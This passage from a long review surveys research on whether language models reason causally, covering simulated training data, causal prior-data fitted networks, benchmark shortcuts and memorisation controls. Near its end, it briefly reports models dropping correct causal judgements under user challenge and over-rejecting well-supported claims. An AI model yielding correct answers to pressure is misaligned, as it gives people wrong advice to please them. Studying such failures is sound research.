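| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.18% | 31.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.48% | 28.90% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.83% | 39.59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.73% | 60.88% |

On nonsense variables, training brought a small model close to GPT-5.5. The gain on medical variables was about half as large, and Qwen3-4B, a newer model of similar size, did better on those without this training. The comparison did not control for compute or settings, so it shows how large the gaps are but not what caused them.

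Accuracy kept rising as the practice set grew from about 22,000 questions to 583,000, with no plateau. Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from systems it had written itself as from systems GPT-5 had written, so the practice material doesn't have to come from a stronger model. This is the study's best evidence that developers can turn compute into causal training data. The supply is still limited, because a model can practise only on the kinds of system it can write. Variety in the mechanisms also seems to matter. When Astorga and colleagues used random graphs with a single logical rule throughout, average counterfactual accuracy on four outside tests was 11% or 12%, depending on the rule, compared with 18% with the language model's programs and 11% with no training.

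Results on outside tests were modest. On ASIA, a standard example network about lung disease, training raised accuracy from 4% to 15.5%. Given several attempts at each question, the model answered correctly at least once on 22% of questions before training and 23.5% after. So on this network, training mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

The tests also cover only one of the four causal abilities, calculating from a given model. Nearly every prompt contained the complete causal model, usually as code. A language model with a Python interpreter could have edited and run that code to get the answer, much as the checker did. The systems are small and mostly deterministic, so the training doesn't cover questions that call for a probability, like the one about Ted's asbestos exposure. Astorga and colleagues add that high accuracy does not prove that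 a model has learned causal mechanisms, since it might rely on shortcuts.

The skill is more useful when the causal model is described in words. On ten-variable medical systems described in prose, the model scored 2% without extra training. Training on nonsense systems described in prose raised this to 8.5%, training on code raised it to 15.5%, and training on code and then prose raised it to 20.5%. Training on code alone helped more than training on prose alone, even though the test was in prose, which suggests that the model learned something about the calculation itself.

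### Learning causal inference or learning the test

Other training studies report much higher scores. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 questions about effects and counterfactuals, with the necessary probabilities in the prompt. It scored 27.2% before training and 51.0% after a warm-up on worked solutions. More worked solutions took it to 70.2%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer and the format, took it to 93.5%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4%.

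When Chen and colleagues reworded the problems and left out the instruction naming the quantity to calculate, scores fell by very different amounts depending on the training method. The model trained on worked solutions scored 31 percentage points lower, while those trained by reinforcement learning scored only 3 points lower on average. The best model also scored 86.5% on problems that require the adjustment formula. Memorising the wording of problems would not explain these results.

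But some of the lead over o3 may come from learning the test's conventions. In the paper's sample question, "appearance" is high in 43.58% of cases when traffic congestion is low and in 5.11% when it is high. The question asks whether, in cases with low congestion, high congestion would have made a high appearance more likely. High congestion would have made it less likely, yet the answer key lists "yes", with a difference of 0.3847. A model that reads such a question literally gets no credit, but training on similar questions can teach a model to match the key. On this type of question, o3 scored 30% and the trained model scored 90%.

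The sample question is also easier than the label "counterfactual" suggests. The system has no confounder, so the calculation is one subtraction. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* that such questions are common. A method from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy was enough to solve 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions they generated at random. They cut that share to 37.9% in their own data, which cover 18 types of question and present the systems in symbols, code and stories.

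Dai and colleagues then compared the two training sets on seven existing benchmarks. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.4% before fine-tuning, 60.2% after fine-tuning on Chen and colleagues' questions, and 68.1% after fine-tuning on the more varied set. When the benchmark that Chen and colleagues had imitated is excluded, the gain from their questions was about one point. Both sets were tested using worked solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how well the gains from reinforcement learning would have transferred. Within the varied set, training on one form of presentation also transferred poorly, raising accuracy by 20.4 points on that form and by 7.6 on the other two.

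Some researchers train models on general rules instead. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a model on many demonstrations of a rule such as transitivity (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C). The demonstrations were simple chains, but the model could apply the rule to longer chains and branching graphs. The same kind of training improved Llama-3.1 8B on Corr2Cause, the benchmark that Roy and Parbhoo later extended. Models fine-tuned on an invented world had struggled to combine its rules into new chains, and demonstrations of chaining may partly fix this weakness.

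To answer counterfactual questions, models need practice at inferring the hidden circumstances, such as Joe's own S. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that many tests skip this step and so overstate what models can do. Its training problems are short programs that require all three steps. Models trained on programs with if-else conditions were tested on programs with loops and on math word problems, and the paper reports that reinforcement learning is promising.

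### How much size still matters

Reinforcement learning helps only if a model can already solve some of the problems. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave models complete ten-variable systems with all their probabilities, and compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the final answers alone. When training and test questions were of the same type, reinforcement learning did better only for models with at least 7 billion parameters, and only on association and intervention questions. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter models rarely got a step-by-step calculation right, and training taught them to skip the calculation and guess. On counterfactual questions, Lu and colleagues saw no model try to infer the chance terms, and hints in the prompt made little difference.

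Astorga and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model did learn, perhaps because the systems it worked on were mostly deterministic and it started with two variables. In Chen and colleagues' study, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% after reinforcement learning, a 14-billion one 93.5% and a 32-billion one 91.6%, so all of the gain from size on that test came between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

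Once a model is large enough, better training data can improve it more than extra size. Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 68.1%, while a model from the same family with eight times as many parameters scored 63.9% without that training. However, larger models had written the solutions the smaller model learned from. *RLVE* (2025) compares two uses of compute more directly, though on general reasoning instead of causal questions. Training a small model on 400 kinds of automatically checked problems raised its average score by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training with more than three times the compute raised it by 0.49 points.

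### Networks trained on simulated experiments

Simulators can also train networks that work on tables of data instead of text. *Do-PFN* and CausalPFN, both from 2025, are "prior-data fitted networks". A simulator draws a causal model at random, generates a table of observations from it, and calculates the effect of an intervention. The network learns to predict that effect from the table. After seeing many simulated tables, it can estimate effects from a real one with no further training.

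The range of causal models in the simulator, called the prior, determines what the network learns. If D is the table and M stands for a causal model, the best possible prediction is an average over the models:

P(Y | do(X), D) = Σ_M P(M | D) × P(Y | do(X), M)

The two lamps' records are equally probable whether Y copies X or a hidden coin sets both, so P(M | D) stays equal to the prior set by the simulator. If half the simulated pairs are copying lamps, the network's best answer is that Y comes on with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 when someone switches on X. If nine in ten are, the probability is 0.95. Neither more simulated tables nor a larger network would change these answers. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls a distortion of this kind "prior-induced confounding bias".

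CausalPFN's simulator assumes that the table records every confounder, while Do-PFN's covers a wider range of causal models. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) tested both, along with a similar network called CausalFM. In one condition, the confounders were in the table. In another, a confounder was hidden, but the table recorded an intermediate step through which the treatment worked, which is enough to identify the effect by a different formula. Lower errors are better:

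| Method | Confounders recorded | Confounder hidden, intermediate step recorded |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| CausalFM | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| Predictive network inside a suitable formula | 0.143 | 0.227 |

CausalPFN's error more than doubled when its assumption failed. Do-PFN's error hardly changed, but Do-PFN was the least accurate of the three when the data included the confounders. The method in the last row combines networks for ordinary prediction with a statistical formula suited to each condition, and has the lowest error in both columns. Choosing the formula requires knowing which condition applies.

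A simulator can show the same patient both with and without the treatment, which no real experiment can do. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), earlier causal prior-data fitted networks did not learn from the two outcomes together. If chance shifts both outcomes in the same direction, comparing them cancels the shared part, so the network can learn the treatment's effect from fewer patients.

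### Leaving the inference to a formal engine

A predictive network placed inside the right formula is close to the inference engine that Pearl proposed in 2018. Some recent systems add a language model to supply the assumptions. *CSQL* (2026), for example, uses a language model to propose causal claims from documents, then combines and queries those claims with ordinary database operations. Anyone can rerun the database steps and get the same result.

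Much of what is hard for language models in causal tests is routine for such programs. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) notes that a direct graph algorithm can choose which variables to adjust for once the graph is available. A program can also pick out the correct answers among a language model's attempts by testing each one against the graph. Taking the most common answer instead, as A-CBO does with yes-or-no questions, can fail when several answers are valid. Suppose 60% of attempts are correct but split evenly among five valid answers, while 20% give the same wrong answer. Each valid answer then gets 12% of the votes, so the wrong answer wins.

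All of this depends on having the right graph. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) states that formal causal inference gives strong assurances as long as the causal model is correct. Even translating a correct description into code can introduce errors. Astorga and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B turn the written rules of a stroke severity scale into a program. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes, but when a language model proposes a graph from general knowledge, there is no written description to check it against.

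### Who supplies the assumptions

The hospital's thousand records supported opposite advice, depending on whether the two groups of patients differed before treatment or the drug created the difference. If a language model gets this wrong, it will choose the wrong graph, and the engine will calculate correctly but give the wrong advice. The records won't reveal the mistake. The engine therefore prevents arithmetic errors, but any causal deficit the model has would still affect its choice of graph.

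Language models have some knowledge relevant to that choice. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) tests them on instrumental variables, which are factors that change who gets a treatment but affect the outcome only through the treatment. It checks whether a model avoids suggesting instruments that researchers once proposed and others later discredited, and whether it rejects them when they appear on a list. GPT-4o recognised some flawed instruments and missed others. A model may recall an instrument's failure from its training data, so success on famous cases would not show that it could judge a new instrument.

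A language model can also help by suggesting factors an analysis might have missed. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) has models suggest hidden confounders and calculate the E-value, which is how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio R, the E-value is R + √(R × (R − 1)). In the hospital's totals, 42% of patients who took the drug failed to recover, against 28% of the rest, so R is 1.5 and the E-value is about 2.4. A hidden factor could account for the drug's apparent harm if it were 2.4 times as common among those who took the drug and multiplied the risk of not recovering by 2.4. The formula doesn't identify such a factor, so a person or a model has to suggest one. Severe illness is strong enough, since it was four times as common among those who took the drug and multiplied the risk of not recovering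 by three to five.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that determining an effect requires both a causal graph and accurate frequencies. Even if a language model has the correct assumption that severity affects both treatment and recovery, it still needs the hospital's records to estimate how much the drug helps.

Human statisticians also get their assumptions from outside the data. Moving the problem into the assumptions makes it easier to inspect, because a doctor can look at a proposed graph and object to an arrow. A larger model trained with more compute may know more about drugs and diseases, and so propose better graphs for questions that people have studied. In the hospital example, the answer depends on whether staff recorded the patients' condition before or after giving the drug. A language model might find that in the study's protocol, but if nobody wrote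 it down, no amount of computation on the records will recover it.

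## Whether models reason about stated causal facts or match patterns

A model given the right causal assumptions may still use them badly. Some tests check for this by putting all the necessary information in the prompt, so that missing data cannot explain a wrong answer. Right answers are harder to interpret, because the model may have remembered the fact or exploited a pattern in the test's wording.

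### Known causes and remembered answers

The early result that optimists cite most comes from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023). They gave GPT-4 about a hundred pairs of real variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 saw only the variables' names, not the tables of measurements that earlier algorithms had used. It was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points above the best earlier result.

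One objection is that people have already written down the answers to nearly all such questions. Kıcıman and colleagues themselves found signs that GPT-4 had memorised part of the data set. The score therefore shows causal knowledge, which is useful for drawing causal graphs, but a model that only recites its training data, which Zečević and colleagues call a "causal parrot", could get the same score. To distinguish reasoning from recitation, a test needs questions whose answers nobody has written down.

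### Two tests that supply the premises

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) built CLadder for this purpose. The program picks a causal graph, some probabilities and a type of question from any of Pearl's three levels, turns them into a short story, and computes the correct yes-or-no answer. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, reprint a CLadder item about patients in a drug trial. Of the patients not assigned the drug, 18% took it anyway and 30% had freckles. Of those assigned it, 59% took it and 29% had freckles. The question is whether taking the drug makes freckles more likely.

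Some unobserved factor may affect both who takes the drug and who has freckles, so comparing takers with non-takers could mislead. But assignment can serve as an instrumental variable, since it affects freckles only through the drug. Assignment raised the share of people taking the drug by 41 percentage points and lowered the share with freckles by 1 point. The estimated effect of the drug is −1/41, a fall of about 2.4 percentage points, so the answer is "no".

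Corr2Cause, which Jin and other colleagues also published in 2023, tests causal discovery from stated correlations. In a typical item, the model is told that A, B and C form a closed system, that A correlates with B and B with C, and that A and C are independent. It must then decide whether A directly causes B. The answer is "yes", because only the graph A → B ← C fits, as in the example of exercise, mood and sleep. If A and C were instead correlated, but independent once B is known, the answer would be "no", because the chain C → B → A would also fit.

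Early models did badly on both tests. On CLadder, where guessing gives about 50%, GPT-4 scored 62% and the first LLaMA model 44%. On Corr2Cause, GPT-4's F1 score, which penalises both false and missed "yes" answers, was about 29 out of 100, little better than guessing. Smaller models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause scored above 90, but their scores fell sharply when Jin and colleagues reworded the items or renamed the variables.

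CLadder scores have since risen far above those levels. On Corr2Cause, GLM-5.1, the reasoning model in Roy and Parbhoo's experiments, still did poorly when it answered each question in one step, but did well when a program split the question into smaller ones.

### Shortcuts in CLadder

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that high scores on CLadder are not evidence of causal reasoning. They generated 9,866 new items with the original program, and the best reasoning models scored between 92% and 95%. Taken alone, these scores look like success on unseen problems.

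They then trained a random forest, a simple statistical method in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Its inputs were features such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities mentioned, and whether words like "increase" or "less likely" appeared. It scored 87% without access to the meaning of the text.

A model could use one such pattern on questions about average effects. Many of these questions give the probability of an outcome without the treatment and then with it, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the right answer, even in items that list seven probabilities.

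Language models can learn such patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on published CLadder items. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The small models improved about as fast as the large ones, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign of superficial learning.

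Commercial models may well have had the same practice. CLadder has been public since 2023, and copies of its data are in many repositories. Clarke and colleagues also cite other researchers' report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced answers in CLadder's style without being asked to.

Clarke and colleagues next deleted the background, the causal graph or both, which lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, which made the answer impossible to calculate. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% that guessing would give.

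Irrelevant words also affected GPT-5.2's answers. It answered one item correctly in all 100 attempts, but was almost always wrong when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". On a nearly identical item with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time.

### Whether shortcuts explain the high scores

These results show that a high CLadder score alone proves little. Clarke and colleagues go further and say that shortcuts learned from CLadder data most likely explain the scores, but their own figures give reasons to doubt this.

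Among the commercial models, only those that reason before answering score above 90%. Switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.2 from 76.3% to 91.7%, GPT-5.5 from 81.4% to 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 84.4% to 93.5%. One would expect reasoning to help this much if the models were calculating, since just comparing two numbers and checking one word takes few steps.

The types of question that each system gets wrong are more telling:

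| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86.8% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Effect on those treated | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Two causes of a shared effect | 100.0% | 58.6% | 94.5% | 69.7% |

The second row has counterfactual questions about deterministic systems, like the firing squad. The forest does no better than chance on these questions, so surface features don't help, yet the reasoning models answer about nine in ten correctly.

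The items in the last row follow a very simple pattern. CLadder's program ignores their numbers and sets the answer by the wording alone. The answer is "no" when the question is whether one cause affects the other, and "yes" when the question is whether it doesn't. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should have learned this one first, but two of the three models did poorly. They may have taken the question too literally. The items report a correlation among selected cases and ask what it means, and a careful reader could reply that it shows neither that one cause affects the other nor that it doesn't. A model that answered "no" to both versions for this reason would score about 50%.

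The forest's success is also less damaging than it sounds, because some of its shortcuts are the right method. If nothing influences who gets a treatment, the adjustment formula reduces to comparing two rates, as in the version of the hospital example with blood pressure. A forest that compares them does the correct calculation without any causal reasoning. To distinguish the shortcut from causal reasoning, a test needs items where the shortcut fails, such as another drug-trial item in CLadder. In that item, the chance of low cholesterol is 71% for patients not assigned to the drug and 76% for those assigned to it. The odd question is whether having a sister makes low cholesterol more likely. Comparing the two percentages suggests "yes". But only 8% of the assigned patients have a sister, against 48% of the others. Dividing the 5-point rise in low cholesterol by the 40-point fall in having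 a sister gives an estimated effect of −12.5 points, so the answer is "no". CLadder has too few such items for them to affect an overall score much.

### What the deletions remove

The deletion experiments need a better baseline than 50%, because some questions can still be answered after a fact is deleted. Suppose 20% of people drink coffee, an alarm rings for 80% of those who do and 70% of those who don't, and the question is whether the alarm rings more often than not. The answer is still yes without the 20% figure, since the overall rate must lie between 70% and 80%.

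Other questions can be answered even with all the numbers removed. The wording alone determines the answer to questions about two causes of a shared effect, but these make up only 4% of the set and would raise a guesser's score by about two points. Common sense probably helps more. CLadder's program gives many of its stories effects that run in a consistent direction, so a model that has to answer "yes" or "no" about smoking and cancer can do fairly well without any figures. Sensible guesses without the figures don't show that the model ignores them when they are present.

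When the variables have familiar names, a reader can also often infer the missing graph, and the probabilities given in the item hint at which formula to use. Accuracy falls only slightly without the graph, which shows that CLadder rarely forces a model to rely on it. The small drop is weaker evidence about whether a model could use the graph if it had to.

The sensitivity to single words is a real defect, but it may be limited to answers given without reasoning. The experiment used questions that ask for an overall probability. GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on this type without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so with reasoning it can't be failing many questions like the one it nearly always got wrong.

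### Chance scores on CounterBench

Finally, Clarke and colleagues argue that success on CLadder does not carry over to a similar test, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,200 counterfactual questions about made-up things with names like "Ziklo". In the simplest type, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on down to Y, and the question is whether Y would occur without X. Harder types change two variables at once, add an observation, or include a common cause. Exactly half the answers are "yes".

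In Clarke and colleagues' tests, nine runs of commercial models, all told to answer in one word, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Two of those runs had reasoning switched on at a medium setting, and they scored 50.3% (GPT-5.5) and 52.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol). So a lack of reasoning can't fully explain the scores.

Neither can a lack of ability, because much older models have done better:

| Model | Answering directly | With prompted causal steps |
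|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% |

These are Chen and colleagues' own results. The last column uses a prompt with instructions to write down the graph, identify the type of question and then work out the answer. They found that 86% of the remaining errors occurred when the model worked out the answer, after it had read the graph correctly. Their procedure takes the model through the three steps of the homework example, with checks along the way and a return to earlier steps where necessary. It raised accuracy to about 90%.

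GPT-4o mini scored almost exactly 50% on four of the five types of question, which may also mean that it gave the same answer every time. The questions could lead a model to do this because they leave some rules unstated. If X causes Y, Y might still have other causes, and if X and V1 "together cause" V2, it is unclear whether either alone would be enough. CounterBench's answer key follows from exact equations, but a reader who has only the sentence must guess which rules apply. A model that guesses wrong, or that considers the question open and always answers "no", would score near chance however well it reasoned. Accuracy figures can't show whether this happened, but counting each model's "yes" and "no" answers would, as would testing the models with a prompt that stated the rules.

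Another result is evidence against the view that shortcuts explain the CLadder scores. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and the open models fine-tuned on 4,000 CLadder items scored between 59% and 72%. The superficial patterns therefore carry over from one test to the other. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns, they should also have beaten chance on CounterBench, but they did not. Clarke and colleagues accept that these models do not seem to rely on the features the forest uses.

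### Replacing names with placeholders

A different way to check for memory is to keep the problem and take away the familiar words. Yu and Zhou replaced the variables in causal questions with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" X₂. They tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion to about a trillion, all answering directly. They used questions about interventions from CLadder and two tests of everyday causal sense, CRASS and e-CARE:

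| Test (score from guessing) | Smaller models, before → after | Larger models, before → after | Drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, interventions (50%) | 61.8% → 54.2% | 64.2% → 57.5% | 3.2 points |
| CRASS (25%) | 74.8% → 47.8% | 91.6% → 62.0% | 15.7 points |
| e-CARE (50%) | 68.3% → 57.2% | 81.1% → 63.0% | 15.1 points |

Model size made little difference to the drop in accuracy on CLadder, and the newer large models dropped about as much as the older ones. The drop was largest in stories where most readers already know the answer, such as those about vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points). In stories about water, accuracy rose by about 9 points. When Yu and Zhou repeated the experiment on CLadder items that already had nonsense names, the average accuracy of the five smaller models did not fall, but it was already near chance and had little room to fall.

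On CLadder, this is good evidence that models answering immediately rely more on what they know about smoking and vaccines than on the figures they are given. But part of the drop occurs because some questions mix up their variables, which causal reasoning can't fix. In the freckles item as Yu and Zhou print it, freckles become X₃ in the premises, but the question asks about X₂, which stands for the word "treatment". In another item, the premises mention people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about "X₂ coffee".

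The larger drops on CRASS and e-CARE mean less because the researchers replaced every noun in those tests, and everyday causal judgments depend on knowing what the nouns refer to. If a question asks what would have happened had a woman touched a fire, nobody can answer it once "fire" becomes X₂. The larger models still got 62% on a test with four options, which suggests that they can answer some questions from sentence structure alone.

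DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, lost about half as much as the large direct-answer models on CLadder and CRASS. On e-CARE, it lost slightly less than they did. About a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer, so these figures are rough.

### Stories that contradict what a model believes

A test can also contradict a model's prior beliefs, rather than use placeholders to remove them. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories that state a chain of causes. In one, a woman's stressful job makes her lose sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful. The job therefore makes her happier in the story, although most people would expect the opposite.

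Using sentences from real web pages, they compared stories that fitted the model's expectations with stories that did not:

| How the model answered | Story fits expectations | Story conflicts with them |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| After writing out steps | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| From a graph the model had drawn | 97.9% | 93.2% |

For the last row, the model listed every cause and effect in the story as a graph, and a simple program then followed the arrows. The model evidently understood the story well enough to draw the graph correctly, but when asked about one pair of events, it relied on what usually happens. In a related experiment, Yamin and colleagues gave the model both the story and the graph, and the graph's advantage disappeared.

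They also found that when a story's events appeared in reverse, with each effect before its cause, models tended to take whatever came first as the cause. This happened more as stories grew longer. Using a graph drawn by the model again avoided most of the errors. By comparison, three graduate students recovered the right order in over 98% of a sample of 150 synthetic stories.

The models were mainly GPT-4o and others of its generation, and none had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect may be out of date. They could extract the causal structure and could follow an arrow in it, but they did not reliably do the first and then the second unless forced to.

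### Three levels in one passage

Most tests use different stories for different levels of causal question, so it is hard to tell whether the counterfactual questions are harder or their stories are. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,145 passages for *METER*, each with three questions, one per level. In one passage, a blocked artery damages a patient's heart over four hours without treatment. The first question asks what caused the lack of blood flow, the second what would follow from a procedure to open the artery, and the third whether the damage would have been less had doctors noticed the blockage at the first screening.

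To limit the role of memory, Li and colleagues kept only causes and effects that three strong models judged to be unrelated when they saw them without the passage. Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20%. These are the scores without worked examples in the prompt:

| | Finding the stated cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 64.5% | 31.3% | 25.9% |
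| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

People score about five points lower in the last column than in the first, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score about twenty points lower. The passage is the same throughout, so its difficulty can't explain the drops. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%, but a wide gap remained.

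Models stop improving at finding a stated cause once they reach 4 billion parameters, but they keep improving at the other two skills in the table up to 32 billion. Larger models are therefore clearly better, at least over this range, at the sort of question that Pearl thought out of reach.

The kinds of wrong answers also varied by question type. When Gemini 3 Flash failed to find a stated cause, it most often picked a true but irrelevant detail from the passage. On counterfactual questions, half of its wrong answers had no support in the passage. In the heart case, such an answer might be that the procedure halves the risk of death, which may be medically plausible but isn't in the text. This resembles the failure that Yamin and colleagues found, in which general knowledge displaced the stated facts. When Li and colleagues marked the relevant sentences for the model, its counterfactual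 accuracy rose by 4.6 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, wrote the second- and third-level questions and answers, which people then edited and filtered. Some of the decline may therefore be due to less clear-cut answers, though probably only a small part, judging by the human scores.

### Seeing the flaw and endorsing the claim

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task closer to judging claims in the news. Each of its 5,147 cases describes some evidence and a causal claim, and the model has to say whether the evidence supports the claim. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they are also more experienced. The model should identify experience as a confounder, ask how equally skilled players score with different balls, and decline to endorse the claim without that information.

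Five models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the flaw in 77% to 91% of a thousand such cases, but only 26% to 42% of the answers both identified it and drew the right conclusion. In about half of all cases, the models identified the flaw and then gave a final answer that didn't take it into account, so a model can evidently use the language of causal criticism without basing its conclusion on it.

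It is unclear how much this depends on scoring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to act on a flaw it had noticed in 55% of these cases. On another set of 1,360 cases, where it only had to accept or reject a tempting claim, it was wrong 1.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.7% for GPT-5.2. The apparent progress with scale may not reflect better reasoning, because every claim in that set was false and a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Geng and colleagues show elsewhere that a model can reject claims too readily. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of unsupported claims, but also 60% of claims backed by sound evidence such as randomised trials.

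They also challenged the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 96.7% of cases at first and 27.3% after a challenge, while GPT-5.2 fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. GPT-3.5 improved from 61.8% to 87.2%, because it corrected all its wrong answers and kept most of its right ones. A model that abandons a correct causal judgement under pressure has a problem more with deference than with causal reasoning, but someone relying on its advice still gets a wrong answer.

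### How people do on the same kind of problem

The human scores on METER are a demanding standard because people are good at reading a passage closely, but people are less reliable when a problem calls for probabilities. Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared people with four language models on problems in which two independent causes share an effect (*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?*, 2025).

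Suppose that a lawn is wet if it rained or if the sprinkler ran, and that each happens on half of all days, independently. On a wet day, rain alone, the sprinkler alone, and both together are equally likely, so the probability of rain is 2/3. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, we should lower it to 1/2, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet lawn. Statisticians call this explaining away. If we know only that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain should also be 1/2.

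People tend to lower the probability of the first cause too little, and to treat the presence of one cause as a sign of the other even when the two are independent. GPT-3.5's judgements often made no sense, but GPT-4o's and Claude's were often closer to the correct probabilities than people's. Yamin and colleagues describe GPT-4o's performance on this task as similar to humans', and point out that each problem is a single sentence about one shared effect, much simpler than a long story.

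People also make errors in causal reasoning, so such errors alone do not show that a model is merely matching patterns. The models in these studies made different errors from people, however. People kept to a story's stated causes but made mistakes with probabilities, whereas models of GPT-4o's generation handled simple probabilities well but lost track of the story.

### Results that survive the controls

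The high scores on known cause-effect pairs do not survive a control for memory as evidence of inference, and CLadder scores from models that answer at once survive only in small part. Reasoning models fare better. Clarke and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning on the published versions of CLadder as well as on their new items:

| Version of CLadder | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|
| New items | 94.7% |
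| Nonsense words for variables | 94.1% |
| Causal relations that defy common sense | 95.2% |

Remembered facts can't help with nonsense words and should mislead the model when the story defies common sense, but neither change made a significant difference. This result and the 94% on counterfactuals that the random forest fails on are together the best evidence that a current model can calculate from a causal description, rather than only recall facts about smoking or apply the forest's rules. The performance could still come from training on CLadder itself, since a fine-tuned language model can pick up regularities that a random forest misses.

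Tests of composition are a useful check on whether a model reasons about stated causal facts, because they measure whether its answers are consistent with each other instead of whether a single answer is right. If A affects C only through B, a model's answer about A and C ought to follow from its answers about A and B and about B and C. In an evaluation by Maasch and colleagues (2025), cited by Clarke and colleagues, OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, was the only model whose performance did not get worse as the problems became more complex.

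Models still fail many newly generated problems. GPT-5.5 solved fewer than half of Astorga and colleagues' problems with nonsense names, although nearly every prompt supplied the causal model. The best models score more than 13 points below people on METER's counterfactual questions, which use passages chosen so that outside knowledge would not supply the causal link. Neither result involves missing information, so the theorems about observational data do not explain them. Instead, the models failed to carry a calculation through or to keep to the text. In these tests, both errors become less common when models are larger, reason explicitly, and write down a graph before answering.

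## Whether models can draw causal conclusions from data

Analysts usually have to decide what a table of records can show about a causal question, with some notes on where the data came from but not all the relevant facts. Several recent benchmarks give language models this task. The model cannot collect more data or run an experiment, so it must either estimate an effect from the records or say that they are not enough to answer the question.

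### From a question to an interval

*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues) includes a study that shows the steps of such an analysis. The economist David Card used a survey of young American men to estimate how much education raises earnings. Men with more schooling tend to earn more, but ability and family background could explain part of this, and the survey does not fully record either. Card therefore based his study design on the assumption that having a four-year college in the county makes men more likely to continue their education, but is otherwise unrelated to their wages once the analysis adjusts for things like region. If that assumption holds, living near a college is an instrumental variable, like assignment to the drug in CLadder's trials.

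The next step is to choose control variables. Wages are higher in cities, which are also more likely to have a college, so it makes sense to compare men who live in the same kind of area. Adjusting for marriage, which the data set also records, is riskier because education may affect whether people marry. Marriage could therefore be a result of the treatment, like blood pressure in the hospital example.

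The calculation comes only after this. The reference answer is that each extra year of education raises the logarithm of wages by 0.132, or wages by about 14%. The standard error is 0.049, so the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 26%. This interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for the possibility that living near a college is a bad instrument, which the survey cannot rule out.

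### Choosing a design and control variables

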